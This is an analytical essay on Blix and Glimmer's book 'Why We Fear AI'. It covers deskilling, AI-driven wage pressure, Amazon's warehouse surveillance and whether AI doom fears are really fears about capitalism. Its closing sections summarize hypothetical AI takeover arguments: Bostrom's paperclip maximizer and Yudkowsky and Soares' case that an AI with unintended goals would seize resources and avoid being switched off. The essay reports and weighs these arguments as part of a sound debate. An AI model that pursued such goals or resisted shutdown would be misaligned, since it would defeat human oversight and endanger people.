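# Ingeborg Glimmer on capitalism, labor and the fear of AI

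## The authors, the book and its main claim

Ingeborg Glimmer is a machine-learning researcher in German industry. She and the linguist Hagen Blix wrote *Why We Fear AI: On the Interpretation of Nightmares* (2025), a short political book. The nightmares are familiar ones about AI, from mass unemployment to human extinction. Blix and Glimmer argue that these are largely fears about capitalism that people have attached to AI. They add that the same story can frighten an investor and a warehouse worker for different reasons, because the two hold different positions in the economy.

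### Glimmer and Blix

In their author notes, Blix and Glimmer describe Glimmer as a tech worker and industry researcher in Germany who works on machine learning. Blix said in an interview that Glimmer is a computer scientist with a background in AI.

Blix is a cognitive scientist in New York City who researches language, AI and political economy. Blix's academic work is on syntax, the structure of sentences. Blix's interest in language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt) began as technical curiosity and became political over a few years.

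Ingeborg Glimmer and Hagen Blix wrote the book together. They also co-wrote *Tech Workers Can Still Fight Silicon Valley’s Overlords* (2025), an article in the magazine Jacobin about organizing in the technology industry, as Hogan (2025) confirms in the podcast notes for *Deskill, with Hagen Blix*. This report therefore attributes claims from the book or the article to both of them. Blix gave the podcast interviews alone, so the report attributes what Blix says there only to Blix, even on points where Glimmer may well agree.

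Common Notions, a press in Brooklyn and Philadelphia, published Blix and Glimmer's book on March 11, 2025, under a Creative Commons license that permits non-commercial copying.

### A flat description of a frightening technology

Blix and Glimmer begin by surveying who is afraid of AI and what they fear. Some worries are concrete: misinformation, biased systems, data centers' energy use, and job losses, over which unions have already gone on strike. Others concern existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They quote the one-sentence public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers include the chief executives of three of the largest AI laboratories, and at least two signers have since received a Nobel Prize. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also calls AI an existential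 risk, while funding or advising AI startups, several of which sell drones, targeting systems or surveillance.

The authors counter all this with a deliberately plain account of the technology. Machine learning, they write, is a set of statistical techniques for extracting patterns from data, often vast amounts of it. These techniques produce a model, a mathematical abstraction of the data, which people can apply to new cases, for example to predict the shape of a protein from its amino acids or choose a move in the board game Go. The "deep" in deep learning refers only to the number of layers in an artificial neural network (more than two). Applying the same techniques to text produces a language model, which matches the statistical properties of what people have written and uses them to continue a passage plausibly.

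Blix explained the training step to Mak in *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, a podcast interview for the left-wing magazine Convergence. In the simplest picture, engineers blank out words in a text, have the model guess them, and repeat this trillions of times while the machine adjusts its own internals. The engineers know each step of that procedure, but they know only in very abstract terms what the model has learned from it.

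The authors call such tools useful and sometimes impressive, but "hardly the stuff of nightmares." Their account of how people build these systems is fair, but it is weaker as an argument that the fears are misplaced. It is hard to predict what a model will be able to do just from knowing that it comes from statistics, and statistics of this kind achieved a great deal with both proteins and Go.

The authors also think the fear can't come simply from machines now using language. The bridge computer in *Star Trek* understands spoken commands of every kind, yet neither the crew nor the audience fears it. So the authors look for another source.

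### The marketing explanation and where it stops

The cynical answer is that the fear is a sales pitch. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, and a buyer or investor may hope to have that power on their side. Blix and Glimmer's main example is a talk that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave at a venture capital conference in 2023. Altman said the best case was so good that it was hard to imagine, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us." To a room of possible investors, both predictions imply that the technology is enormously powerful.

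OpenAI's stated goal makes the pitch even larger. Its charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A company that hopes to sell one tool for nearly all paid work gains a lot if people believe the tool is close, and frightening them is one way to convince them. The authors take the pitch more literally with weapons companies, since military customers want to buy destruction.

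Fear of extinction is also useful for public relations. If the survival of humanity is at stake, the harms AI already causes look minor, and a company can brush them aside. The authors' examples include energy use, discrimination, mass surveillance, deepfakes, and lost income for artists and dock workers.

Blix and Glimmer accept all of this but think it explains only why Altman might tell a frightening story, not why the story works on people who have nothing to sell. They cite doom headlines from *The Times*, Fox News, CNN and *The New York Times*, and ask why such stories resonate with readers who own neither a chatbot nor an automated weapon. News outlets do sell attention, and doom attracts it, but that leaves open why doom attracts attention. Plenty of advertising fails, so part of the reason this advertising worked has to lie with the audience.

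Blix also objects to the marketing explanation because of its political effect. In the interview, Mak brought up Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two prominent critics of AI hype who treat predictions of doom as the mirror image of the hype. Blix agreed that much of the doom talk is a strange form of advertising, but worried that people who hear "hype" understand "just hype" and stop looking at what the systems do in practice.

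Blix's example was the US State Department, which, in Blix's account, uses a language model to scan the social media posts of people on student visas for speech about Palestine. The model will misread some posts, so a debunker could fairly say that it does not work as its sellers promise. But if the purpose is to frighten people into silence, the errors help, because people who cannot tell what will set off the system keep quiet about much more than people who know exactly which words to avoid. One can doubt Blix's reading of the department's purpose and still accept that unpredictable censorship is harder to evade.

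The introduction does not consider a simpler explanation, that people may fear extinction by AI because they have heard arguments that it could happen and found them convincing. Villarreal (2025) makes this objection to the whole book in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a mixed review in the socialist magazine *Cosmonaut*. Villarreal argues that writers on AI safety have explained their reasons at great length, and that Blix and Glimmer never take those reasons seriously. This is a real gap, because it is much easier to accept that a fear is "really" about something else once someone has shown that the stated reasons for it are bad.

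### Chiang's remark, and the question of who "us" is

The authors take their answer from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Chiang was a guest on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the question was whether we should fear a superintelligent AI that can replicate itself. (A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.) Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism," specifically about how capitalism will use technology against us.

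The blog post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* has a longer extract, which includes an argument for this that Blix and Glimmer leave out of their introduction. Chiang asked listeners to imagine that the whole world ran on the principles of a country like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would then worry much less about a new technology, because their fear is that companies will use it to cut costs by cutting staff. Some technology might still be harmful in such a world, but he thought people could weigh its merits and drawbacks as technology.

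This works well for the fear of losing a job, but less well for the fear Klein had asked about. A welfare state softens a layoff, but it is hard to see how it would help against a machine that nobody can control. The race for profit may lead companies to build such a machine carelessly. That would make capitalism a cause of the danger, but the danger would remain, so a fear can be about both capitalism and AI.

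Blix and Glimmer add to Chiang a question about the word "us." If capitalism uses technology against some people, then other people are the ones using it. The authors use two terms to identify those other people.

Capital means assets, such as machines, patents or money, that their owner uses to make a profit and so to acquire more assets. Whether something is capital depends on its use. A family's car for shopping trips is not capital, but the same model is capital in a rental fleet, and the rental company will get rid of it when it stops earning. Class is a person's position in the economy, above all whether they live from owning assets or from working for those who do. A warehouse company pays its forklift driver a wage for the hours worked, while its shareholders get part of the profit without having to work there. If the company then buys a self-driving forklift, it dismisses the driver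 and the shareholders benefit from the saved wages.

The authors point out that Schmidt is far more likely to use technology than to suffer from its use. So if Chiang is right, the nightmares of billionaires and those of union members "must be about rather different things." Blix and Glimmer's publisher gives an example in an early description of the book. To workers, a story about an AI uprising may be about tools that they made themselves and that come back as an alien power over them. The same story may equally express a fear of revolt and revolution, presumably felt by those whom a revolution would dispossess.

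"Must" seems too strong. People of different classes can share a fear, as they did in the pandemic, and many people do not fit neatly into one class. A well-paid engineer, for example, lives on a salary but may also own a fair amount of stock. The authors also vary in how much they claim. Blix's web page for the book includes the claim that fears of AI "are actually about capitalism." In chapter one, the authors more cautiously describe a "suspicion" about what speculation on superintelligent AI is "often" about. The cautious version is easier to defend, and it allows for fears that really are about AI.

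### How the book proceeds

The book has two chapters in its first part, three in its second, and a four-page conclusion. The introduction and chapter one are free on Blix's website. For the later chapters, this account draws on quotations and summaries in reviews and on Blix's interviews.

Chapter two also depends on the term neoliberalism, which is the policy and outlook, dominant since about 1980, that leaves as much of society as possible to markets. In Blix's everyday example, a government privatizes the railways, the service gets no better, and passengers blame the government even though it no longer runs the trains. Defenders of such policies have long said that there is no alternative to them. In a passage from the end of the chapter, which Working Library's *Promises and perils* reproduces, Blix and Glimmer argue that an unstoppable AI sounds believable to people who have heard this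 for decades.

In outline, the chapters argue as follows:

1. **"Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence."** A machine that its owners must run for profit seems to have a will of its own, and people who imagine a superintelligence often have that will in mind.
2. **"Resistance Is Futile: There Is No Alternative."** AI continues five older developments: tools that their users cannot understand, labor that disappears from view, the enclosure of public text (turning something held in common into private property), impersonal bureaucracy, and the belief that nothing else is possible.
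3. **"Who Knows the Future: AI, Oppression, and Control."** To judge by the title and by the summary of part two in Jim Loter's Goodreads review (2025), states use AI in war, policing and border control to extend a power over people that they already have.
4. **"On Summoning Demon Gods: AI in the Economy."** Companies point AI above all at their own employees, to automate supervision and to lower wages, partly through deskilling (changing a job so that the employer no longer has to pay for skill), as the extracts in A Working Library set out.
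5. **"Which Side Are You On: Professionals and Technocracy."** Professionals and managers fear AI because it threatens to treat them as companies already treat the people below them, an argument that Villarreal quotes at length and finds a bit too neat.

According to Loter, Blix and Glimmer end the book by addressing the hope that a superintelligence would solve humanity's problems. They offer climate change as a counterexample. People already know its cause, and Blix and Glimmer argue that capitalism, not a lack of intelligence, keeps them from acting on it.

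## Deskilling, wages and control at work

Blix and Glimmer's economic argument is easier to test than their interpretation of nightmares, because it is about what companies pay people and why they buy machines. The argument is also older than AI. Blix told Mak that anyone who wants to read a single book about AI should read Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

### The machinist and the $30 part

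Braverman, who had worked in industry and was never a professor, started from an observation by Charles Babbage, a nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. As Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* explains, Babbage saw that an employer who divides a job into tasks can buy exactly as much skill as each task needs. Suppose an eight-hour job contains two hours of work that only a craftsman can do and six hours that anyone can do. If a craftsman does the whole job at $30 an hour, it costs $240. If the craftsman does only the two difficult hours and someone on $15 an hour does the rest, it costs $150. The job costs less, even though nobody works any faster, because the employer no longer pays a craftsman's rate for simple work.

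Braverman thought that Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of "scientific management," understood this better than anyone else of his time. In Taylor's system, managers collect what the workers know about a job, do all the planning themselves, and tell the workers how to do each step. Taylor wrote openly that the system would reach its full potential only when the men running the machines were "of smaller caliber and attainments, and who are therefore cheaper."

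A machine can go further and do the skilled part itself. Blix's example is the machinist who cuts complicated metal parts with great precision. Between about the 1940s and the 1970s, employers moved from lathes guided by a machinist to machines controlled by computer. The operator supplies a three-dimensional model, and the machine calculates the path of its cutting tools. The machinist may still know how to cut the part, but the employer no longer has to pay for that knowledge. Blix uses "deskilling" to mean this loss of the bargaining power that came with a skill, even though the worker still has the skill.

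Blix then compares deskilling with a plain gain in productivity. The labor cost of a part is the time it takes multiplied by the hourly wage, so an employer can cut the cost by reducing either one:

| | Hours per part | Hourly wage | Labor cost per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | $30 | $30 |
| Faster machine | ½ | $30 | $15 |
| Deskilling | 1 | $15 | $15 |

(The podcast's automatic transcript gives the lower wage as $50, but the arithmetic only works with $15.) Both changes save the company the same amount, but only deskilling halves the worker's hourly wage. So a company that cares only about profit has no reason to prefer a technology that saves time over one that lowers wages.

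This seems right, and it explains why people misunderstand each other about productivity. A Working Library points out that workers usually mean getting more done in the same time, while companies often mean getting the work done for less. The faster machine can also harm workers. If the company sells no more parts than before, it needs only half the hours, and some of the machinists will lose their jobs.

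Braverman wrote that a fairly small group of workers could run an automatic factory themselves if they all learned the engineering and shared the routine tasks. He blamed employers, rather than the machines, for instead developing the machines' capacity "to separate control from execution." According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), critics have accused him of nostalgia for artisans' work, and many sociologists of labor dismissed the book. A more serious objection is that employers want control over workers only as a means to profit, and can sometimes make more money by training people and giving them more autonomy. If so, deskilling is not inevitable, though employers will always be tempted by it.

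### Why deskilling repeats

The people who design and program the computer-controlled machine now have a scarce skill. A company will pay for that skill only if it saves more elsewhere. In Blix's example, no company would pay the machine's maker $20 more to save $15 on the machinist. Each round of deskilling therefore creates a smaller, better-paid group and lowers the wages of an older one. It then becomes worthwhile to transfer the new group's knowledge to a tool as well. Blix calls this deskilling "recursive" and notes that the machinist's trade was itself once the new skilled job.

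Braverman had already seen signs of deskilling among engineers. To design a car frame plant in the 1950s, the A. O. Smith Company rated its engineers, split the design into segments, and asked group leaders to "put on blinders" about everyone else's part. By the time Braverman wrote, an engineer could enter the desired performance of a small electric motor on a form, and a computer could design the motor from it.

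Engineers' pay had also slipped relative to that of factory workers. Braverman cites the economists David Blank and George Stigler, who compared the median engineer's salary with the pay of full-time manufacturing workers. With the 1929 ratio set at 100, it had fallen to 66.6 by 1954. But Blank and Stigler explained the decline by the supply of engineers growing even faster than demand, which is different from a machine taking over their skill. Engineers may also have been earning more than before while factory workers caught up.

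Blix thinks that AI now threatens everyone who works with language or images, as computer-controlled machines once threatened machinists, and that artists objected early because they recognized what was happening. Apple gave them an image of it in May 2024 with "Crush," an advertisement for the iPad Pro. In it, a hydraulic press flattens musical instruments, paints, cameras and other tools, then opens to reveal a thin tablet. Apple presumably meant that the tablet contained all those tools, but many artists saw their own work being crushed, and Apple apologized. Because the advertisement was for a tablet and not an AI system, it is better evidence of how artists felt than of what was happening to their pay.

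Blix and Glimmer apply the same reasoning to the "10x engineer," a legendary programmer worth ten ordinary ones to a company. In a passage A Working Library reproduces, they write that the extra value is literally the wages the company no longer pays the other nine. A Working Library adds that the tenth engineer isn't safe either, because if a company requires all its engineers to learn the same AI tools, any of the other nine could do the remaining job, which holds down its pay.

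The calculation is correct if the company wants only as much software as before. A company with a long list of unbuilt products might keep all ten engineers and build ten times as much.

### Cheaper work of lower quality

AI can lower skilled workers' pay without matching the quality of their work. Blix and Glimmer argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay in the magazine Liberal Currents, that buyers routinely give up quality for a lower price. Plenty of IKEA furniture does not survive a second move, and plenty of fast fashion falls apart within months, yet both captured their markets by starting at the cheap end. Blix suggested to Mak that AI companies would offer something like 20 percent lower quality at an 80 percent lower price. Mid-range products would then disappear, along with the jobs of the people who make them.

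Translation fits this model well. A client who used to pay for a full translation can get a rough one from a machine for almost nothing and offer a translator a lower rate to correct it. The client still needs the translator's skill, but negotiations now start from the price of the machine's version.

The case of public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who can't afford a lawyer, is more troubling because the buyer and the user are different. If a government accepts a weaker defense to save money, the defendant bears the consequences.

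The threat can also work before a company has replaced anyone. Blix and Glimmer compare the talk of AI "employees" to the meetings at which managers warn staff about the dangers of joining a union. They also argue from supply and demand that a new substitute for a skill lowers the price of that skill. They imagine a licensed therapist supervising ten chat windows at once, or junior programmers whom companies can pay as unskilled labor after a few weeks' training in writing prompts. These are predictions, and the threat works only as long as employees believe it. They will presumably stop believing it if the cheap substitute keeps failing.

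### Amazon's cameras

Employers also use AI for labor discipline, which means controlling how and how fast people work, including through monitoring and the threat of dismissal. Blix's main example is Amazon, which uses video software to score how well and how quickly warehouse workers stow goods. Blix treats this as the deskilling of managers, since judging workers used to be part of a supervisor's job. In a passage that Villarreal quotes, Blix and Glimmer add that Amazon automated the monitoring before the stowing because monitoring was easier. It only requires knowing the rules, while stowing also requires handling the goods.

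The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) draws on interviews with 33 current and former employees to describe what appears to be the same system. Three cameras at each station register where the worker puts each item. They largely replace the handheld scanner, and Amazon says this saves crucial seconds per item. Amazon puts the software's accuracy at 95 percent. In the remaining cases, a reviewer in India or Costa Rica watches the video and decides. Reviewers watch up to 8,000 videos a day, some for as little as £212 a month, and software times them as well. In one ranking of 25 reviewers, the fastest averaged 5.7 seconds per video and the slowest 13, and the bottom four names were in red.

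A former supervisor in California told the Bureau that stowing had 30 or 40 rules, and that the camera system generated many of the error reports. Enough errors could lead to a formal warning. Amazon denied using the system to coach workers about such violations and said that the cameras only track inventory. It also accused the reporters of choosing a few misleading anecdotes.

Even by the workers' account, people still did some of the supervising. A human supervisor read the reports, and badly paid people on other continents did part of the "automated" supervision, making decisions that trained the software to work with less of their help. The cameras both save time and make people easier to watch, so a company can get Blix's two kinds of savings from one purchase.

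Algorithms are another such tool. Fairwork (2024) describes how one sets the pace for Amazon's warehouse workers in Britain, who call their target "the rate." But the law can change how workers experience such targets. Since 2022, California has banned targets that prevent proper breaks, and a worker there told the Bureau that managers no longer regularly reprimanded people for falling behind.

### Are errors the right thing to criticize?

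Governments use similar software on people they do not employ. The US State Department scans student visa holders' posts as part of a program called "Catch and Revoke." The program involves AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of accounts, according to an Axios report that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

Blix claimed that the program's mistakes make it more frightening. In their essay, Blix and Glimmer say they don't think the mistakes trouble the department. They believe it wants more deportations and less of a certain kind of speech, and that both aims depend more on reaching many people than on reaching the right ones. They see the same pattern in the police's use of face recognition. Researchers can predict that the software will misidentify Black people more often than white people, but not who will be next, so all Black people have reason to worry.

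Villarreal thinks bias is the wrong thing to criticize in police face recognition and would rather object to the surveillance itself. If statistics can reveal a bias, engineers can probably remove it once they are under enough pressure, and the police will then have unbiased face recognition and a good answer to their critics.

Blix and Glimmer partly agree, since they write that face recognition without errors would still serve a racist system. But they also say that errors are what make these tools so effective for repression. Villarreal has a point there, because a government that could correctly identify all its critics would probably frighten them just as much.

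However, Villarreal's confidence that someone will fix the errors depends on outsiders being able to count them. According to Brookings' *Trump’s immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*, about 1,800 foreign students and exchange visitors at 280 colleges and universities abruptly lost their visas in April 2025, many without an explanation. It is unclear how many of these cases involved AI. When no reason is given, outsiders can't tell which cancellations were mistakes, so a government content with the mistakes is under little pressure to correct them.

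### Wages and hiring so far

The $30 example shows what one company saves on one part, not that wages fall across an economy. Suppose the part sells for $60, and the company uses a faster machine to save $15 and cuts the price by the same amount, to $45. The company then needs to sell twice as many parts to keep all its machinists busy. Only some products would sell that much better at the lower price. Customers who save money also spend it elsewhere, and new machines create new tasks.

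Braverman's own figures show such an offset. The number of Americans who produced goods kept rising from 1820 to 1970 despite mechanization, because output grew too. Their share of nonfarm jobs stayed between about 45 and 50 percent until 1920, then fell to 33 percent by 1970.

Past alarms about automation have also often been wrong. Monthly Review, a socialist magazine sympathetic to Braverman, concedes that people in the 1950s mostly exaggerated the danger of mass unemployment. The economist David Autor (2024) said the fear that AI would lead to fewer jobs was misplaced, at a time when US unemployment was back at its pre-pandemic low. Teles (2026), in *KI nimmt uns nicht die Jobs, sondern die Löhne* ("AI isn't taking our jobs but our wages"), expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys in the short run, but also expects employers to use it to push down wages. Tawil (2026), in *The AI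 Labor Debate*, leaves open whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them, create new ones, or do all three at once.

The clearest example of skill moving into an AI tool comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies based on what it had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents. On average, it helped agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work declined slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

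This looks a lot like Braverman's machinist, because an employer has less reason to pay for experience that a tool can supply. But the economists measured output but not pay. They also found signs that agents learned from the assistant, which supports Villarreal's objection that motivated people can use AI to gain skills. Villarreal used a language model to write a working application in a few days in a largely unfamiliar programming language. Villarreal also doubts that companies mainly use AI to bring weak workers up to standard, and argues that software companies use it to speed up their existing workers and then keep fewer of them.

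Early evidence showed very little change in pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were far weaker.

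Young workers in the United States have fared worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP. In the August 2025 version, they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and the change appeared much more in employment than in pay.

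In the simplest version of the deskilling argument, AI lets a beginner do an expert's job, so employers should keep the beginners and drop the experts. They seem to have done the opposite, which fits Villarreal's picture of fewer, faster, experienced workers. It also fits the "10x engineer" fairly well, except that companies may never have hired many of the other nine engineers.

Average wages can miss this kind of harm because they leave out people who were never hired. Any effect on wages may also be delayed. Braverman expected workers displaced by machines to hold down everyone else's pay by competing for the remaining jobs, and a growing number of unsuccessful applicants could do the same.

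### Is AI output still cheaper but worse?

Blix and Glimmer's comparison with fast fashion assumes that AI's work will stay mediocre, which is now out of date for software. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put this length at about an hour for the best public model of March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has continued to rise steeply.

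A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work. Most of METR's tasks are in software, often with answers that a computer can verify, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can do the work of a therapist or a public defender. Where models do the work well, though, customers don't need to insist on a human to get a good product. That weakens Blix and Glimmer's prediction that AI will make products worse, but it strengthens their argument about bargaining power, because an employee who asks for a raise then competes with a substitute that is cheaper and about as good.

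## Reading stories of superintelligence as stories about capitalism

In their first chapter, Blix and Glimmer try to explain why so many people imagine AI killing everyone. Lower wages and cameras in warehouses are good reasons to dislike AI, but they don't explain this fear. Blix and Glimmer argue that people sense a mind in the economy and in a chatbot's replies, where there isn't one, and then confuse the two.

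### A will that belongs to nobody

Blix asked Mak to imagine a chief executive of ExxonMobil who reads about climate change and decides to leave the oil in the ground. Investors expect lower profits, so the share price plummets. The shareholders vote the chief executive out, and the successor resumes drilling. Even if all these people were replaced, shareholders included, the company would still behave as if it wanted the oil.

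In the book, Blix and Glimmer call this a will that is "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's." Boards and shareholders make the decisions, but competition punishes those who decide differently. A machine acquires this will when it becomes capital. An oil well can extract oil when it is only a tool, but it must do so once it has to earn its owners a profit. They compare it to the brooms in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which an apprentice enchants to carry water and then can't stop.

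Villarreal thinks capitalists have more choice than this suggests. When they face little competition, they can decide together not to invest, and Villarreal argues that they have done so for decades while industry decayed. A founder who holds most of a company's votes is also hard to remove. So capitalists do face pressure, but less than the ExxonMobil example suggests, and it is strongest where rivals are close behind.

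The cultural critic Mark Fisher called global capitalism centerless and thought that people could not really grasp this. They still feel that somebody must be in charge, even when they know that nobody is. The railway passengers in Blix's example, who blame the government for trains it no longer runs, make this mistake.

### A mind behind the text

The other half of the argument comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of it is about concrete risks of language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from text. But Bender and her co-authors also argued that people can't help imagining a mind behind words.

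Ordinary conversation depends on this habit. If someone at dinner asks whether you can pass the salt, you work out that they want you to pass it. Blix's example is "I ate some of the cake." Listeners conclude that some cake is left, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all." People do this automatically, and according to Blix they do it with a chatbot's sentences even when they know that nobody wrote them.

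Blix and Glimmer argue that the only technology people have known to act as if it had a will is technology run for its owners' profit. So when a machine starts to talk, people imagine that the same will is speaking, and they picture a future AI that, like capital, wants more without limit.

The support for these steps is uneven. People do imagine minds behind text, as when they apologize to a chatbot. But the idea that they give those minds a profit motive is a conjecture, which chapter one supports with parallels but doesn't test. The comparison with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" also causes a problem. Goethe wrote the poem in 1797, long before there were oil companies, and the Greek satirist Lucian told a version of the story in the second century. Apparently people can fear a tool that won't stop even if they have never lived under capitalism. Capitalism may still be why the old story appeals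 to people now, but then it is one source of the fear among several.

### The paperclip machine

Blix and Glimmer's main example is the story of the AI that makes paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. In the story, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so its highest goal is making paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom retold the story with an AI built to manage a factory. He chose a silly goal to illustrate that a machine can be extremely intelligent without having goals that any person would consider sensible.

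Blix and Glimmer read the story as the sorcerer's apprentice retold in a factory. Businesses already turn the planet into products without a stopping point, and Blix told Mak that the oil well "is already doing this." Blix and Glimmer would therefore have expected the factory to show that the story is about capitalism, but people who tell it blame the machine's intelligence.

A paperclip company would stop once nobody wanted to buy more paperclips. The authors could reply that the company's real goal is profit, which has no such limit. But Bostrom's story works just as well with an AI that a university builds to calculate digits of pi, which nobody could sell. The story depends on the machine pursuing one goal and giving no weight to anything else.

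The comparison may even support Bostrom. Companies consist of people with consciences who have to obey laws, yet companies have done enormous damage by pursuing a single number. This gives us little reason to be relaxed about a far more capable machine with a single goal.

### Why the machine seems unstoppable

Chapter two is about why people also find it believable that nobody could resist such an AI. Blix and Glimmer argue that this is because AI combines five things people already know from recent capitalism.

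One is tools that their users can't understand. Blix remarked that it would be absurd to say you know how to use a hammer but not how it works, yet most people could say that about email. In a passage that Villarreal quotes, the authors recall that people could once open the back of a transistor radio and look at the circuits, while manufacturers now glue smartphones shut. With AI, even the experts can't see how it works inside. Villarreal replies that researchers are making progress in working out what happens inside these models.

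Hidden labor is another parallel. A language model depends on the work of everyone who wrote the text it learned from, but a user sees only the model. The machinist's knowledge disappeared into a machine in much the same way.

Blix and Glimmer also call training a new kind of enclosure. In the original enclosures, English landowners fenced off common land, and villagers could no longer graze their animals there. Villarreal objects that public text usually stays where it was after a company trains a model on it. They concede this, and Blix told Mak that the internet "still exists" but reappears inside the machines. Villarreal adds that anyone can download many of the models, and that socialists shouldn't defend intellectual property.

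I think Villarreal wins this one.

Readers lose nothing when a model learns from a web page, unlike villagers, who lost their grazing when the common was enclosed. The writers' complaint is that a company sells something made from their work without paying them, which is closer to unpaid labor than to enclosure.

The fourth feature is bureaucracy. Someone turned down by a model, like someone turned down by an office, often can't find out who decided or why. Blix and Glimmer add that AI and neoliberalism have a common ancestor in the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose ideas Margaret Thatcher admired. Blix pointed out to Mak that the original paper on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, cites Hayek.

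The citation is real, but it is weak evidence of shared politics. In that 1958 paper, Frank Rosenblatt cited *The Sensory Order*, Hayek's book about how the brain classifies sensations. Hayek did describe brains and markets in similar terms, as systems that use knowledge that no single part has, but this similarity doesn't make neural networks neoliberal.

The last feature is the sense that there is no alternative, and Blix's account of it draws on the other features. For decades, people heard that they had to trust economists, who supposedly described facts of nature. They also got used to trusting experts about how their tools work. Now the experts say that they don't understand AI either, so it can seem that only the AI itself, which can talk, understands how it works. People can then easily come to think that there is no alternative to whatever the AI wants. This account is ingenious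 and may well describe how some people feel about AI, but the experts' ignorance is also a direct reason to worry.

### What each class is said to fear

Blix suspects that owners like stories of AI doom because the stories resemble their own position on climate change. Most capitalists would presumably prefer a habitable planet, Blix told Mak, but they can't imagine giving up their wealth, so the disaster seems inevitable to them and a story about a catastrophe that nobody can stop feels true.

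Amazon's software scores workers, and for people in their position the story is closer to a description of their working lives. Blix grants that the software serves the company's interests and that its scores still go to a manager. But the workers experience a machine with power over them, and it is natural to wonder what happens if machines take over everywhere.

Blix and Glimmer argue that professionals and managers fear being treated like the people below them. The authors say that Amazon's surveillance software reminds them of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, while a robot that puts goods on shelves does not. They conclude that people higher up find the prospect of such treatment "as scary as the thought of death."

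Villarreal doubts that people find surveillance software scarier than robots, and suggests reading the comments under any Boston Dynamics robot video. Villarreal thinks people fear general abilities that anyone could use for any purpose, so robots become more frightening as they become more dexterous. Blix and Glimmer mention in passing that fear of robots comes from fear of lower-class uprisings, and Villarreal thinks this remark fits that explanation better than their own.

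The history also fits these explanations poorly. Villarreal says that the movement warning of AI doom began almost 20 years ago among socially isolated teenagers on forums such as LessWrong, not among ambitious professionals in Silicon Valley. Fortune (2026) says the claim circulated for years among AI researchers and on the forums of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, before it reached mainstream politics. The idea arose well before any language model could hold a conversation, so people's tendency to imagine minds behind text can't explain where it came from, though it may help explain why it spread.

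Geoffrey Hinton does not easily fit the theory about professionals. His research underlies modern neural networks, and Mak says that the book examines him at length. He left Google in May 2023 and warned publicly about the technology. Chapter one gives the example of a researcher who fears being fired for discussing risks, and Hinton escaped that kind of pressure by leaving. But he was a famous scientist at the end of his career and had little to fear from deskilling, so it is hard to see his warning as anxiety about status.

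The method may also be impossible to prove wrong. The publisher's description of the book suggests that a story about an AI uprising expresses a fear of revolution, while Blix tells Mak that owners have climate change in mind. Either fear would fit the theory, and so would many others one could attribute to owners.

### The case that the fear is correct

Even a correct explanation of why a fear appeals to people doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Someone may be afraid of flying because of a childhood nightmare, and the plane may still have a faulty engine. Villarreal complains that Blix and Glimmer never check whether the danger from superintelligence is real, as one would have to inspect the engine.

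Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime researchers on the dangers of superintelligence, set out the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In brief, it goes like this:

1. Engineers don't write an AI's goals into it. They train it until it behaves well, without knowing what it has learned.
2. Many different goals could produce good behavior in training, so the AI will probably end up with goals that nobody intended.
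3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch the machine off.
4. An AI far more capable than people could therefore take what it needs, and people would die even if it had nothing against them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about a draft of the book of the same name, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarizes Yudkowsky's warning that an AI would kill everyone in pursuit of "whatever strange goal it ended up with." He compares this to what humans did to earlier hominids.

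No step requires a profit motive, so a government laboratory or a workers' cooperative could make the same mistake. Blix's own description of how engineers train a model supports the first step. The later steps are more open to dispute. For example, training might produce goals close enough to the intended ones, or engineers might notice a problem while they can still correct it. These questions are about machines, so we can't answer them by interpreting stories of superintelligence.

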